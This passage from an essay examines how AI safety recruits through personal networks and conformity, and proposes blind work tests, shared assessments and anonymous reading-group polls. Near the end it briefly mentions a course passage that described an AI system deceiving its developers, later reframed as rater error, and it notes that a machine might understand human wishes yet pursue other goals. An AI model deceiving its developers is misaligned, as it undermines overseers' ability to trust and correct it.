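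This is one person's memory, and most people in her position don't write about it at such length. But surveys of entrants miss people like her, who had the right skills and friends but hadn't joined the field. Her friends didn't persuade her, and they made the question harder for her to think about. If others react the same way, recruiting through friends can deter some of the experienced people that people in the field say it needs.

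Telling newcomers to think for themselves may not solve this. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls being told to form his own beliefs rather than work on problems because smarter people cared about them. He found the advice so stressful that he almost gave up on entering the field. He had come to see having an independent opinion as one more thing others expected of him.

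### Other fields have friends too

Defenders of AI safety can fairly say that every research field recruits through personal connections. Professors take on students whom colleagues recommend, and Transformer notes that academics date one another so often that they have a name for the difficulty couples face in finding two jobs at the same university. AI safety was bound to become close-knit because it was a small field that worked almost alone for a decade.

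But older fields have ways to limit the damage. A biologist's friends may get her a job, but strangers review her papers, and a rival department may try to prove her wrong. AI safety researchers publish much of their work on their own forums. In 2023, Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not using the usual machine learning conferences and journals, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academic review forces researchers to explain their work to someone who doesn't already agree with them, though it has serious faults. Transformer reports that some overworked computer scientists hand their reviewing to ChatGPT.

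People in AI safety also disagree with one another, sometimes sharply, which they wouldn't do if everyone simply copied the first two members of the field. They disagree about how likely disaster is, whether safety-minded people should work at AI companies, and whether development should stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one popular kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed it partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

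But most of those arguments are between people who already think AI risk deserves a career. Anyone who decides it doesn't will probably move to other work and leave the debate. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly connect within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. People in AI safety can therefore disagree widely about methods while rarely questioning whether AI risk deserves a career.

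The defenders' best reply is that AI researchers outside AI safety were conforming too. When Krueger's labmates stared at him over drinks in Montreal, few of them had studied the question. Hyvärinen learned from her professors that the real dangers of AI were bias, surveillance and lost jobs, and that fear of an evil AI came from films. A popular online course from her university taught that it was reasonable to assume a superintelligent machine would realise we didn't want the planet turned into a paper clip factory. After reading about AI safety, she could explain that this didn't follow, because a machine might understand what people want and still pursue something else.

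Avoiding her worried friends wouldn't have made Hyvärinen more independent, because she would have heard more from colleagues who weren't worried, and few of them had examined the arguments either. Leaving people to their existing circles isn't a neutral alternative to recruiting them, since sceptics conform too, though that doesn't make the believers right.

### Tests without names

Employers can reduce their reliance on friends by advertising jobs openly and asking applicants to do a sample of the work. If the marker can't see who wrote the sample, a stranger should score as well as a friend who gives the same answer. Many AI safety organisations already advertise openly and set work tests, but none seems to have published a comparison of whom it hired when markers could and couldn't see applicants' names.

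One organisation in the 2026 interviews reported that some candidates with impressive CVs for an operations job did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. An employer who had relied on CVs or reputations might have picked the wrong person.

Work tests are far from perfect, though. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of hiring research and estimated a correlation of 0.33 between work-sample scores and later performance. For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, they estimated 0.42. With a correlation of 0.33, about 61% of people who score above average on the test will be above-average workers, compared with 50% of people chosen at random.

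Hiding names can also backfire. When the French public employment service tested anonymous CVs in a randomised experiment, the firms that took part became less likely to interview applicants from ethnic minorities. Those firms had volunteered, and may already have been making allowances for minority applicants that they couldn't make without names. An AI safety employer that anonymised applications to hire more people from outside its usual circles might have the same problem, because it couldn't tell that a candidate had learned the subject alone.

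Tests also take up applicants' time. If 500 people each take a four-hour test for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total. An employer could start with a 30-minute task and give the four-hour test only to the best 20, which would cut the total to 330 hours. It could also pay those 20, so that people without savings could afford to take part.

Organisations could go further and share a test. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American scheme in which graduates of any subject took a single national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency for a two-year paid post. AI safety has no single employer, but several organisations could agree to recognise one another's results. An applicant who narrowly missed one job would not have to start again with the next.

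Blind tests don't protect independent judgement, since someone can pass them all and still have copied her views from a friend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. More simply, reading groups could ask each member to write down how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and why, before anyone speaks. The organiser could then read out the answers without names. That would recover some of the separate opinions that a cascade hides, and a doubtful member would find out whether she was the only one.

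Course organisers can also act on the doubts members raise. Hyvärinen objected to a passage in her course that described an AI system as deceiving its developers, when she thought the people rating its behaviour had simply made mistakes. The course designer read her account, agreed that AI safety researchers had often explained the problem badly, and rewrote the passage.
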